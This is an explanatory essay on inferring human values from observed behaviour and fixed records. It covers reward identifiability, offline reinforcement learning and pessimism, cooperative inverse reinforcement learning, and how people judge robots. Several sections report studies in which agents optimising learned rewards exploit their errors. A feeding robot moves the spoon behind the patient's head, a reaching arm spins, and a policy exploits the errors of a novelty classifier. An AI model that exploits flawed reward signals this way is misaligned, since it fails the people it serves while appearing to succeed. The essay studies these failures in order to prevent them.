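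In the paper's medical example, an agent chooses between two treatments, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers. Blood pressure is at a healthy level in 40 per cent of patients. Among those patients, everyone recovers with treatment 1 and half recover with treatment 0. Then all patients start taking another drug that brings their blood pressure to the healthy level. Nobody has observed how the other 60 per cent respond to either treatment at that level, so overall recovery could be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent with treatment 1, and from 20 to 80 per cent with treatment 0.

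Treatment 1 might therefore be as much as 0.4 worse than treatment 0, and treatment 0 as much as 0.8 worse than treatment 1. With no data, either could be worse by as much as 1, so the observed behaviour narrows the range but doesn't settle which treatment is better. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the data equally well. In the first, recovery after the change is 80 per cent with treatment 1 and 20 per cent with treatment 0. In the second, it is 40 per cent with treatment 1 and 80 per cent with treatment 0. An agent with the first model will keep giving treatment 1, while an agent with the second will switch to treatment 0.

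If more than two thirds of the patients had healthy blood pressure to begin with, the same recovery rates would rule out treatment 0. Prediction works better the more common a circumstance was before an intervention made it universal. Experiments on some of the variables can narrow the bounds further. But if the observer and the agent know only that something about a variable will change, and not how, past behaviour doesn't rule out any action.

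Harm and fairness raise a further problem, because judging them means comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. In the original environment, treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 cures 40 per cent. Treatment 1 might cure everyone whom treatment 0 would cure, in which case giving it harms nobody. Or the 40 per cent whom treatment 1 fails might be exactly the patients whom treatment 0 would have cured. An agent that gives treatment 1 could believe either. According to the paper's introduction, behaviour alone can't reveal an agent's view of harm, but the theorem on harm is milder, since it gives a range for the share of patients harmed, here from 0 to 40 per cent.

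Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair if the agent believes the same person would have done equally well as a member of another group. If members of one group score 0.7 on average, then as far as an observer can tell, the agent might believe they would have averaged anything from 0 to 1 in the other group. An equal score is always within this range, so the observer can never establish that the agent thinks it is being unfair. The range is also too wide to establish that the agent thinks it is being nearly fair.

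### When the agent is a person

Developers who train an AI agent often know its utility, at least roughly, because they chose the training signal, but nobody chose Ana's utility. Bellot and colleagues consider a related case, in which an agent has come to pursue something other than the Y the observer sees. Suppose we know only that when a patient recovers by the official measure, the agent counts it as a success at least 90 per cent of the time. The two bounds in the medical example then widen from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. With no known link between recovery and the agent's goal, both fall to −1, so the agent's behaviour rules out nothing.

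If the agent were a doctor instead of an AI, the hospital's files would show recoveries but not how the doctor weighed them against pain, cost or a patient's wishes. To get any bound, the observer needs a figure like the 90 per cent, which is a claim about the doctor's values. The observer could try to infer that figure from the doctor's choices, but would need to know the doctor's beliefs.

The other assumptions are also less likely to hold for people. Ana wrongly thinks that half of all repotted plants die, so she isn't grounded even in her own kitchen. Bellot and colleagues also assume that the observer has a record of everything the agent takes into account. That assumption fails if a person feels the soil before deciding and the observer has no record of what they felt. Estimates of each decision's effects may then be wrong.

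The ambiguity about harm matters more for a machine meant to learn values than for one that only predicts, because doctors with very different moral positions can write the same prescription. One doctor might give treatment 1 believing that it harms nobody, while another might accept that 40 patients in 100 will lose a recovery so that 60 others can have one.

### How much variety do human records contain?

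People have left records of life under very different dynamics. They have farmed deserts and flood plains, with and without pumps, and have lived through droughts, wars and sudden price rises. Rolland and colleagues point out that the theorems can apply to one person in a changing world instead of two people in different places, provided that the person's values stay fixed and the person adapts. They see particular promise in economics and finance, where conditions change constantly.

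Crises can be especially informative because they force choices that ordinary life doesn't. On a normal morning Ana can have both healthy basil and a dry floor, but if a pipe bursts she may have to choose which to save first. An observer can also learn from failure. In one of Villin and colleagues' tests, some mazes had no route to any goal, and the expert's aimless wandering there showed that it valued all the non-goal squares equally.

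Nobody knows how large the angles between real human environments are. The experiments behind these theorems used random environments, grids, mazes and simple models of medicine and company investment. The variation in human environments may also not be the right kind, because observations from different circumstances usually come from different people. If gardeners in dry regions water less than gardeners elsewhere, water may cost them more, or they may care less about lawns. Following one person through a change avoids that problem, but the person's values may change too. Ana may come to hate wasting water during a drought. She is also more likely to be careless or misinformed in an emergency, so the theorems' assumptions are often least safe in the periods when the dynamics change most.

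Rolland and colleagues proved that if a situation includes something that no action affects, such as the weather, then observers can't identify the reward, however many experts they watch. Suppose Ana gets 100 points for every rainy morning. She can't make it rain, so none of her choices would reveal this reward. Not knowing about it does no harm as long as the machine can't make it rain either. In a simulated grid with changing winds, a machine that watched four experts could act optimally under any other pattern of wind, although the reward remained ambiguous.

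The ambiguity matters once a machine can affect what people had to take as given. Films of people watering their plants don't show how much they would mind if thousands of machines emptied the town's reservoir. Records of how towns manage their water might help, since some officials and companies act on that scale. But the learner would have to combine their choices with Ana's and assume that they all care about the same things.

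The films of Ana's kitchen also don't vary who acts, since a person waters the basil in every one. Any reward function that fits the films would fit just as well with a bonus or penalty of any size added for each action that a machine performs. In Villin and colleagues' terms, this is an error that more films of the same kind can't reduce. People have used thermostats, dishwashers and autopilots for decades, which gives some evidence of how they feel about machines acting for them, but mostly in narrow tasks. Ana may want healthy basil and not mind how she gets it, or she may like having a plant to look after. Her year on film fits both, because she has never had a machine that could look after the plant for her.

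## What happens when an agent optimises values learned from a fixed record?

Suppose Ana's machine has turned its film, or a file of her judgements, into a reward function that fits the record well. It now searches for the policy with the highest total score, so errors in the reward function matter much more than they would if the machine copied Ana. A clone waters dry soil because Ana did, and the score a reward function would give to emptying the whole tank into the pot doesn't affect what it does. But a machine that searches for high scores will empty the tank if that score is high enough, even if the score is wrong.

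### Why a search finds the errors

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, illustrate the problem with a choice among equally good actions. The learner estimates each action's value from noisy records, and its errors average zero. They still average zero if it picks an action for some unrelated reason, but if it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick the one with the luckiest records. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest estimate is on average about 2.5 points too high with 100 actions and about 3.2 points too high with 1,000.

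The overestimate does no harm in this example, because every action is equally good. In real records, the largest errors tend to be in the estimates for actions that people seldom take, and people often avoid an action because it is bad. An agent that picks the action with the highest score can therefore choose one that people had good reason to avoid.

### Accurate reward functions, useless robots

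*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem for rewards learned from comparisons. Its simulated robots had to move a jointed arm to a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, a known formula served as the true reward. The researchers made 324 recordings by mixing a trained expert's actions with random ones, with the share of random actions ranging from none to all. They used the formula to pick the better recording in each of the 52,326 possible pairs.

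They fitted a reward function to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model and trained a policy to score as high as possible on it. For comparison, they trained another policy on the true reward. To test the learned reward function, they checked how often it picked the better of two recordings that it hadn't been fitted to:

| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success when optimising the learned reward | Success when optimising the true reward |
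|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

The comparisons came from a formula, so a confused or careless judge can't explain the failure. The learner's input also included everything it needed to work out the true reward. The search for a policy worked too, because it found one that scored highly by the learned reward. In the reaching task, that policy scored 45.0 by the learned reward, while the much better policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4. By the true reward, their scores were −42.7 and −5.6.

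The feeding robot shows how this can happen. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from in front. Let d be the distance in centimetres from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. The true reward for position is like −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. The learned reward was more like −d. The two agree while the spoon is in front of the mouth, but when it is 20 centimetres behind, the true reward is −20 and the learned reward is +20. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. The test recordings couldn't reveal the error because the researchers had made them the same way as the training recordings.

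In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun as fast as it could. Joint speed was not part of the true reward, but it was slightly higher in the better recordings, so the learned reward function gave it a small positive weight. A weight of 0.01 per unit of speed, for instance, would add only 0.05 points at a speed of 5 but a whole point at 100, and a spinning arm reaches speeds that the recordings don't contain. Tien and colleagues call inputs like joint speed distractor features. When they removed all the distractors, the reaching robot did far better, and the more they left in, the worse it did.

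Removing distractors didn't help the feeding robot, because the spoon's position does matter and the learner was wrong only about how it matters. So knowing which facts a person cares about isn't enough to prevent this kind of failure.

### What accuracy on the record leaves out

Tien and colleagues also hid the food from the reward learner, which could see the spoon but not whether it held anything. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success at feeding fell from 97 to 4 per cent. A policy trained on the true reward couldn't see the food either, yet it succeeded 99 per cent of the time. Learning the right reward may therefore require information that the robot doesn't need to carry out the task.

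A larger reward network came closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the recorded behaviour (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but it was further away on the behaviour that the optimised policies produced (0.707 against 0.598). Random errors in the judgements also left test accuracy as high as before, or even raised it, while the resulting policies got much worse. A developer who chose the reward function with the best test accuracy could easily have chosen one that led to a worse policy.

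More comparisons helped in some tasks. The feeding robot succeeded 6 per cent of the time with 780 comparisons, 44 per cent with 7,140 and 60 per cent with the full set. The scratching robot's success rate stayed close to zero however many comparisons were used, and improved sharply only when the reward function was given a ready-made signal for whether a scratch had taken place. In a running task where the true reward was essentially forward speed, the learned reward was roughly right with either of the two larger sets of comparisons. Optimising a learned reward therefore doesn't always fail, but accuracy on recorded comparisons is a poor predictor of when it will.

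### When the record includes the right rewards

Optimising can fail even when the reward doesn't have to be inferred. Offline reinforcement learning starts from a record of situations, actions, rewards and next situations, and looks for a policy that earns a high total reward. The 2020 tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes this as answering "what if" questions. To do better than the people in the record, the learner has to act differently from them, and the record doesn't directly show how that would turn out.

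Learning from a fixed record is attractive because the learner can combine pieces of different recordings. In the tutorial's example, a kitchen robot with recordings of one soup made with onions and meat and another made with carrots and cucumbers could probably make a soup with onions and carrots. The method can also work well in practice. One system learned to grasp objects effectively from about 500,000 recorded attempts, although further practice improved it considerably.

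The trouble comes from how learners estimate Q(s, a), the long-run total to expect after taking action a in situation s. They usually calculate it one step at a time:

Q(s, a) = reward + γ × (highest Q available in the next situation).

Suppose moist soil is worth 1 point a morning and γ is 0.9, so keeping the soil moist for good is worth 10. Watering dry soil earns 1 point and leads to moist soil, so its correct score is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Now suppose the learner's network wrongly gives a score of 20 to emptying the tank onto moist soil, which Ana has never done. The formula takes the highest score available once the soil is moist, so the score for watering dry soil rises to 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, even though Ana has watered dry soil hundreds of times.

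A learner that could try things out would empty the tank once, find the pot waterlogged and lower the score. An offline learner never gets that correction, so its errors can build up with each round of calculation. The tutorial shows this with a simulated running robot, whose performance improved early in training and then collapsed while its estimates of its own success kept growing. A larger record didn't generally prevent this, although it resembles overfitting, where a learner memorises the quirks of a small sample.

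### Choosing by the low end

The most common remedy is pessimism, which means scoring each option at the low end of the range consistent with the data. Suppose Ana's machine chooses how much water to give on a dry morning. A moist pot the next day is worth 1 point, a dry one 0 and a waterlogged one −5. Ana gave 100 ml on 400 mornings, and the next day the soil was moist 90 per cent of the time and dry otherwise. She gave 150 ml on four mornings, and the soil was moist every time. She never gave 500 ml. The machine estimates reward by fitting a straight line through the two recorded averages, so it predicts that 500 ml will score even higher.

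We can calculate the low end with Hoeffding's inequality. If scores lie between −5 and 1, then with 95 per cent confidence an option's true average is above its recorded average minus 7.34/√n, where n is the number of records. With no records, the low end is −5.

| Water given | Times recorded | Estimated score | Low end | True average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 ml | 400 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
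| 150 ml | 4 | 1.00 | −2.67 | 0.40 |
| 500 ml | 0 | 1.70 | −5.00 | −5.00 |

A machine that acts directly on its estimates gives 500 ml and waterlogs the pot. Capping the estimate of 1.70 at the maximum of 1 would still leave 500 ml tied for the best score. If the developers allow only amounts that appear in the record, the machine gives 150 ml. That amount actually waterlogs the pot one time in ten, but there is a 66 per cent chance that four mornings in a row will go well. A pessimistic machine correctly gives 100 ml.

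Jin and colleagues proved a general guarantee for this approach. For a single decision, the argument takes only a few steps. Call the amount subtracted from each estimate its penalty, and suppose no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty. The option that the learner chooses is then worth at least its own low end, which is at least as high as the low end of the best option. The best option's low end is in turn at most two penalties below its true value. Therefore

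shortfall ≤ 2 × penalty of the best option.

For a sequence of decisions, the bound is twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path, averaged over chance events.

The bound doesn't depend on the other options, so the requirement on the record is much milder. Many earlier guarantees needed a record that covered everything well, including foolish actions that nobody takes. This one only needs the record to cover what the best policy would do. If it does, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded runs. Jin and colleagues also proved that, for a standard class of problems, no method can do much better with the same data.

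If the best policy is missing from the record, the guarantee is empty. Suppose 150 ml were the ideal amount and never waterlogged the pot. With four records, its penalty is 3.67, so the bound on the shortfall is 7.34 points, which is more than the whole range of possible scores. The machine would keep giving 100 ml. Even if every result were good, the record would need about 250 mornings before the low end for 150 ml exceeded the low end for 100 ml.

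### Pessimism in a neural network

A neural network's inputs are often camera images or long lists of numbers, so the learner can't simply count how often it has met a situation. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, get round this by changing how the network learns its scores. Besides the usual error in fitting the record, training tries to make the following quantity small:

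α × (average Q of the actions the new policy favours − average Q of the recorded actions).

This lowers the scores of actions that the policy is likely to choose but people didn't take, and raises the scores of actions that people took. If the policy chooses actions just as people did, the two averages cancel. The number α sets the strength of this adjustment. Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. In their tests, the method often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier offline methods. On several sets of human recordings, it was the only one that could beat plain copying.

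The formula in their theorem shows how strongly the method penalises a policy for departing from the record. For a single decision, ignoring sampling error, the estimate for a policy that always takes one action is too low by α × (1/p − 1), where p is how often people took that action. The estimate is too low by α if they took it half the time, and by 99α if they took it once in a hundred times.

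That pull helps when the people in the record were good at the task. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that on mixtures of expert and random recordings of two simulated robots, conservative Q-learning did worse as the share of random recordings rose. Because the penalty depends on how common an action was in the record, it can favour clumsy actions that were recorded often.

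### Pessimism about what people want

In the examples so far, the learner knew the reward for each recorded outcome and was unsure only about the outcomes of its actions. A passive learner is also unsure about the reward. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) extends pessimism to rewards learned from people's comparisons. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

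Even under these favourable assumptions, the usual method of choosing the reward function that makes the recorded judgements most probable can fail. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which a policy that maximises this reward loses at least 0.1 points on average, however many comparisons there are. Suppose a file of Ana's tastes contains 999 comparisons of basil with mint and only one of basil with chives, in which Ana preferred the chives. A higher score for chives makes that one result more probable, so the learner gives chives the highest score allowed and orders them. But if chives are really worth 1 point less to Ana than basil, she would still choose them in a single comparison 27 per cent of the time. More comparisons of basil with mint wouldn't correct the mistake.

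A pessimistic learner would score chives by the lowest value that one comparison leaves plausible, so it would choose between basil and mint. Zhu and colleagues proved that its shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, as long as the comparisons cover the good options well enough. They add that developers of language models already use something similar. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human rankings, was penalised during training for moving too far from its starting point. Such a penalty makes sense because, as Gao and colleagues observed in 2022, a policy's true reward first rises and then falls as the policy is pushed to score higher on a learned reward.

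Pessimism helps less when the learner has only demonstrations. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, asked which reward functions can be confirmed from a fixed record. Their method sorts candidates into those that certainly make the expert's behaviour optimal, those that certainly don't, and those that can't be classified from the record. Developers could use it to check a reward function before an agent optimises it.

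Lazzati and colleagues proved that if the record contains only an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, every confirmed reward function gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative, in every situation the expert visits. This leaves out reward functions under which the expert accepts a lower immediate reward for a later benefit. Suppose Ana waters her plants every dry morning. She dislikes carrying the watering can, which lowers her reward by 0.2 points, but moist soil is worth 1 point the next day. This is an ordinary reason to water, but the film can't confirm it because it never shows what happens to dry soil that nobody waters. For all the learner knows, the soil would become moist by itself, and then watering would be a mistake.

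A confirmed reward function therefore can't represent Ana putting up with a chore now to get something better later. It mostly means "do what Ana did", and the researchers conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is then close to behaviour cloning and has the same limitations. A second set of recordings, in which somebody does something else, solves this problem. If those recordings show that unwatered soil stays dry, the learner can confirm a reward function that gives watering a negative reward.

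### Does pessimism make transfer safe?

A pessimistic learner's penalties measure only the ignorance that comes from having too few records, so the learner won't necessarily avoid everything it doesn't know. These guarantees therefore don't show that acting on learned values is safe in general.

Jin and colleagues write that pessimism removes "spurious correlation", by which they mean luck, such as four good mornings in a row with 150 ml of water. Most people use the phrase for a correlation that holds throughout a record without being causal. The penalty gives little protection against that kind, because it shrinks as records accumulate. Kumar and colleagues note that with unlimited data, an extremely small penalty weight α is enough for their guarantee. A misleading cue that appears in every recording therefore ends up with almost no penalty.

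*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses six small grid worlds to study such cues. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water is a near-perfect sign of success. A learned reward function may then reward still water, which an agent can produce by stopping anywhere. In the simplest of the three worlds, the standard method scored 12.9 points on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2, because some runs learned the right goal and others the wrong one. With comparisons chosen to be informative, the average was 18.1. But the statistical evidence for the improvement was weak, and in a task where the agent walks to a particular door, the choice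 of comparisons made hardly any difference.

Whether pessimism would help this agent depends on what it counts as unfamiliar. If it considers each input separately, still water is familiar, and more recordings would make it more so. If it considers combinations of inputs, it can give a low score to still water away from the goal, which it has never seen. The agent could also keep both candidate reward functions, one for reaching the goal and one for still water, and score each option by the lower of the two. It would then walk to the goal and stand still, which satisfies both. But this works only if the true reward function is among the candidates and some option satisfies all of them. If the floor shook at the goal, the water would never settle there, and the lower score would give the agent no reason to go.

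A learned measure of unfamiliarity also has errors that a search can exploit. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish recorded behaviour from new behaviour, and subtracted a penalty from the learned reward when the robot strayed from the recordings. The robots did even worse than without the penalty. The researchers attribute this to the search exploiting the classifier's errors as well, though they think a different kind of penalty might succeed.

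The guarantee also fails when there is a hidden confounder, but for a different reason. Jin and colleagues assume that the recorded results of an action are what anyone would get by taking it in the same recorded situation. This is false for the doctors who gave the strong drug mainly to severe cases, if the files don't mention severity. With a million files, the penalty for each drug is less than a fifth of a percentage point, so a pessimistic learner would wrongly treat it as almost certain that the weak drug is better.

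Staying close to the record is valuable because it preserves people's unwritten caution, much as copying does. But a machine that stays close won't do much that people haven't done already, and it also preserves their mistakes. It can also do something new without detecting it. If ten thousand machines each give 100 ml, each is choosing a familiar amount in a familiar kitchen, so a penalty based on kitchen records would not account for their combined effect on the town's reservoir.

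Pessimism gives a machine a reason to avoid unfamiliar situations, but it is least helpful once the machine is in one, because it gives no guidance about what people would want it to do there. For example, if a leaking roof waterlogs the basil, the machine has no records of waterlogged pots. Its estimates for watering the pot and leaving it alone then have the same low end, so it has no reason to prefer leaving it alone.

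### Fixed comparisons and fresh ones

A person who saw the spoon go behind the patient's head would immediately say that this was worse than feeding the patient. The fixed set of comparisons contained no such judgement because none of the recordings showed this behaviour. An obvious remedy is to collect new judgements of what the trained system does.

Developers of language models have to decide how much to train on a finished file of comparisons, in which other models often wrote the answers, and how much to have the model write new answers and get those judged. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to their own answers and to answers from an existing file, using 2,000 prompts. Depending on the model, its own answer was more probable in 84 to 96 per cent of comparisons. A finished file therefore consists largely of judgements about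 answers that the model is relatively unlikely to give, a coverage problem much like the robot's.

*CroCo* (2026), a paper on tuning language models across several languages, tested how much it matters where the training answers come from. The researchers trained a model called EuroLLM-9B on comparisons between its own answers, then repeated the training with answers from another model, aya-3B, keeping everything else the same. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings with its own answers, but with aya-3B's it gained at most 1.7 points, and in many settings it gained nothing or got slightly worse. The researchers attributed this to the source of the answers rather than their quality, and the fact that aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when trained on its own answers supports that. A smaller model's answers might still be less useful for training a larger one, so the experiment doesn't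 fully separate the two explanations. Training on the outside comparisons still worked better than training the model to imitate outside answers.

Fresh judgements do not fully solve the problem. Tien and colleagues tried them on their robots in a preliminary experiment. In each of 50 rounds, they made ten recordings of the newest policy, compared these with one another and with the old recordings, and trained the reward function and the policy further. The comparisons were correct because they came from the true reward formula. The learned reward still predicted them well, but the robots still performed badly. A learner can find out from new data that one trick is bad and then find another.

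Fresh judgements can also correct only the errors that the judge can see. A person who compares written answers without checking the facts will rate a confidently stated error just as highly after seeing many more answers from the same model.

Collecting fresh judgements requires letting the learner act. This is easy with text, because a bad answer does no damage if only a judge reads it. A feeding robot can practise in a simulator, as Tien and colleagues' robots did, but the judgements are then about a simulated patient.

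## Does watching people show what they want a machine to do?

Ana makes herself a coffee every morning. Suppose a machine learns her reward function exactly and adopts it as its own. It would then try to get coffee for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the coffee example to explain why knowing what someone wants isn't enough. The robot should instead learn to get coffee for the person. The paper proposes giving the robot one permanent aim, to score well by the person's reward function, and letting it learn what that function is.

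That settles who gets the coffee, but Ana may also care whether a person or a machine makes it. She has never had to judge most of the outcomes a machine could cause, and living with the machine may change what she wants.

### Working well and teaching well

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the problem as a game between a person and a robot. The person knows θ, the parameters of her reward function, and the robot doesn't. Each sees what the other does, and both receive the same reward, which is set by her reward function. Nobody has to instruct the person to teach or the robot to learn, because teaching and learning both increase that reward.

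In one version of the game, the person acts first while the robot watches, and then the robot acts alone. If the person acts as though no robot existed, the robot's best strategy is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that ignoring the robot isn't always the person's best strategy.

In their example, a paperclip is worth θ points to her and a staple 1 − θ, and for all the robot knows, θ could be anything from 0 to 1. She can make two items, either two of a kind or one of each. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples:

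| What she makes | Her points from it | What the robot infers | What the robot makes | Her points from that |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Two staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5, and 0.25 on average | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50.0 |

She gives up 0.02 points of her own and gains 4.1 from the robot. If she makes two staples and the robot makes 90, the total is worth 92(1 − θ), compared with 51 if she makes one of each and the robot makes 50 of each. So she does better by making one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

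Her ordinary behaviour shows which of her own options is best. The robot has different options, and to choose among them it needs to know how strongly she prefers staples, which it can't tell from her choosing two staples.

Most records show people going about their ordinary activities, not teaching a machine, and a learner has to interpret them that way. If the robot interprets a person's ordinary work as teaching, it will conclude from her two staples that θ is below 0.45, which rules out the true value.

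Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a map before the robot took over from a random position. A demonstrator who collected as much reward as possible went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. A demonstrator who took the robot's learning into account visited other good areas as well. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot did better after the second kind of demonstration. The demonstrators were programs, so this doesn't show how well real people teach. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues solved larger versions of the game without assuming that the person is rational, and the simulated human still chose actions that taught the robot.

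### Do people hold machines to the same standards?

Ana's films can't show whether she would mind a machine doing the watering. Psychologists have collected some evidence on questions like this by asking people to judge humans and machines in imaginary cases.

*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported the first comparison of this kind, in two online experiments with 316 participants in total. In the scenario, four miners are on a runaway train that will kill them when it hits a wall. A robot or a human at a switch can divert the train onto a side track, where it will kill one other miner. Participants expected a robot, more than a human, to divert the train. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz) reported three further studies, in which people blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for diverting the train. The reverse was true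 for a human.

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, used the same mine train with 1,002 American adults, each of whom read one of four versions:

| Who is being judged | Diverting the train is permissible | They should do it |
|---|---:|---:|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
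| The engineers, for programming the robot to do it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People gave much the same answers about the repairman and the robot, and the 5.6-point gap in the last column could easily be chance. According to Chen and Xie, Malle's group also found, across thirteen studies, that people apply similar norms to humans and robots in such dilemmas. The difference that has held up is that people blame a human less than a robot for doing nothing.

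Mentioning the engineers made more difference. Compared with the robot whose programmers weren't mentioned, 10 percentage points fewer people said the programmed robot should divert the train, and 13 points fewer said the engineers should program it to. Both differences are statistically clear, but the corresponding differences from the repairman, 5 and 8 points, are not.

Developers who train a robot on films of repairmen are in the same position as the engineers, but the films show only what repairmen do. Chen and Xie suggest two reasons why people might judge the engineers more strictly. A program sets a rule for every future accident, whereas a repairman makes one desperate choice. People may also object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. Their data can't separate the two explanations, though Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found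 the objection to machines deciding in driving, law, medicine and war.

Judgements about an imaginary train are weak evidence about real machines, and all of Chen and Xie's participants were American. Still, about seven in ten people gave the same answer for the repairman and the robot, so human norms look like a reasonable first guess for a machine in this dilemma. They may be a worse guess in other situations. Chen and Xie cite a 2025 study by Kneer and Viehoff in which people were more likely to want an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of total benefit when sharing out scarce resources.

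### The scorpion in the bedroom

People care about far more outcomes than they ever get to react to. Ana, for example, would run away from a scorpion in her bedroom, but she has never found one there, so no film shows her doing it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) uses this kind of case to introduce the value generalisation problem. Even a learner that is right about everything people have reacted to has to predict how they value the rest.

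Statistics can sometimes fill the gap. Spotify can recommend a band that someone has never heard because it has data on what millions of other people listen to. But this doesn't work for outcomes that nobody has experienced, such as the effects of a new technology, and it works badly for outcomes that matter to someone for personal reasons. The problem also gets worse as machines become more capable. Picking the next song requires information only about tastes in music, but a machine that could cause a catastrophe needs information about what people would think of that catastrophe.

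Yet people make such predictions easily. de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a complete stranger, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. The cousin presumably values his health, and a scorpion threatens it. de Font-Reaulx argues that most values depend on others in this way, so a learner can infer them from one another as well as from behaviour. The value of an outcome o is

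V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself, and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that it affects. Impact(o, x) is the average value to expect from x if o happens, minus the average value if it doesn't. Suppose a sting would cost Ana 50 points, and a scorpion in the bedroom raises the chance of one from zero to 20 per cent. The scorpion is then worth −10 points to her, even if she has nothing against scorpions as such. The calculation should use do(o), so that the scorpion counts only for what it causes and not for what it is a sign of.

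Knowing why someone values a thing also helps when circumstances change. De Font-Reaulx imagines Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A learner that records vaccination itself as rewarding will continue to treat it as rewarding even if she turns out to be immune. If it has instead learned that she is trying to avoid flu, it will stop doing so, because the injection no longer serves that purpose. This criticism is too harsh on methods that calculate Q from a reward function and the dynamics, since they already distinguish what is rewarding from what leads to it, though only for outcomes that their designers put into the model.

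The proposal offers an argument and a formula but no tested system. Behaviour also remains ambiguous, since Miriam's vaccination also fits a wish to keep a job that requires it. The learner needs to know her beliefs too, because the formula uses the probabilities she would assign. If those beliefs are false, it isn't clear what a helpful machine should do. De Font-Reaulx leaves open the case of a smoker who values smoking only because he thinks it hardly affects his health. The machine could serve the wish he has now or the one he would have if he knew the harm.

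Another gap is in r(o), the part of a value that doesn't come from anything else. It is easy to predict that people would mind a catastrophe, because it would destroy almost everything that anyone is known to care about. It is harder to predict whether Ana would mind a machine that listens at her door to learn when she gets up, if it never tells anyone and her coffee is always ready on time. If she would mind, it may be for no further reason, and then we couldn't infer it from her other values.

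### What people have left unbroken

People's surroundings contain some evidence about what they avoid. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice sends a robot across a room to a door and forgets to mention a vase in its path. The robot hasn't seen Alice do anything, but it can see that the vase is still intact even though she has been living there.

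The robot considers many candidate reward functions. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways Alice could have acted that would leave the room as it is now. Suppose somebody who didn't care about the vase would break it on one crossing in ten. The vase would then have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving 50 crossings, whereas it would certainly survive if Alice always walked round it. An intact vase is therefore about 200 times as probable if she cares about it as if she doesn't.

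In small simulated rooms, the method learned to avoid the vase and which changes Alice would accept. It also learned positive aims, such as picking apples after finding some in a basket. In one room, a toy train was running and a battery was missing from the supply, so the robot inferred that using up batteries to keep the train going was acceptable. Two simpler methods, which penalised side effects in general, treated this as damage to avoid.

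The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She had never had a reason to go near the vase, so the robot couldn't tell from its being unbroken whether she cared about it, and walked through it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes she had never taken, on which she would have had to avoid the vase.

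In a more serious example from the researchers, people want the air to contain oxygen, but the method wouldn't infer this because they did nothing to put the oxygen there. Nor would it infer that Ana wants her bedroom free of scorpions, since she has done nothing to keep them out. Something that people have left intact is evidence of what they want only if they could easily have damaged it. A robot about as big and strong as Alice can learn a lot this way in her house. But a machine much more capable than the people it learns from can also damage things they never endangered.

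In these experiments, the robot started with an exact model of how the rooms worked and a list of the relevant features. It couldn't have learned either from a single view of the room.

### When the machine changes what people want

Everything so far treats Ana's values as fixed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) notes that psychologists have long accepted that people's surroundings and past behaviour can shape their preferences. A machine that acts becomes part of Ana's surroundings, so it can shape her preferences too.

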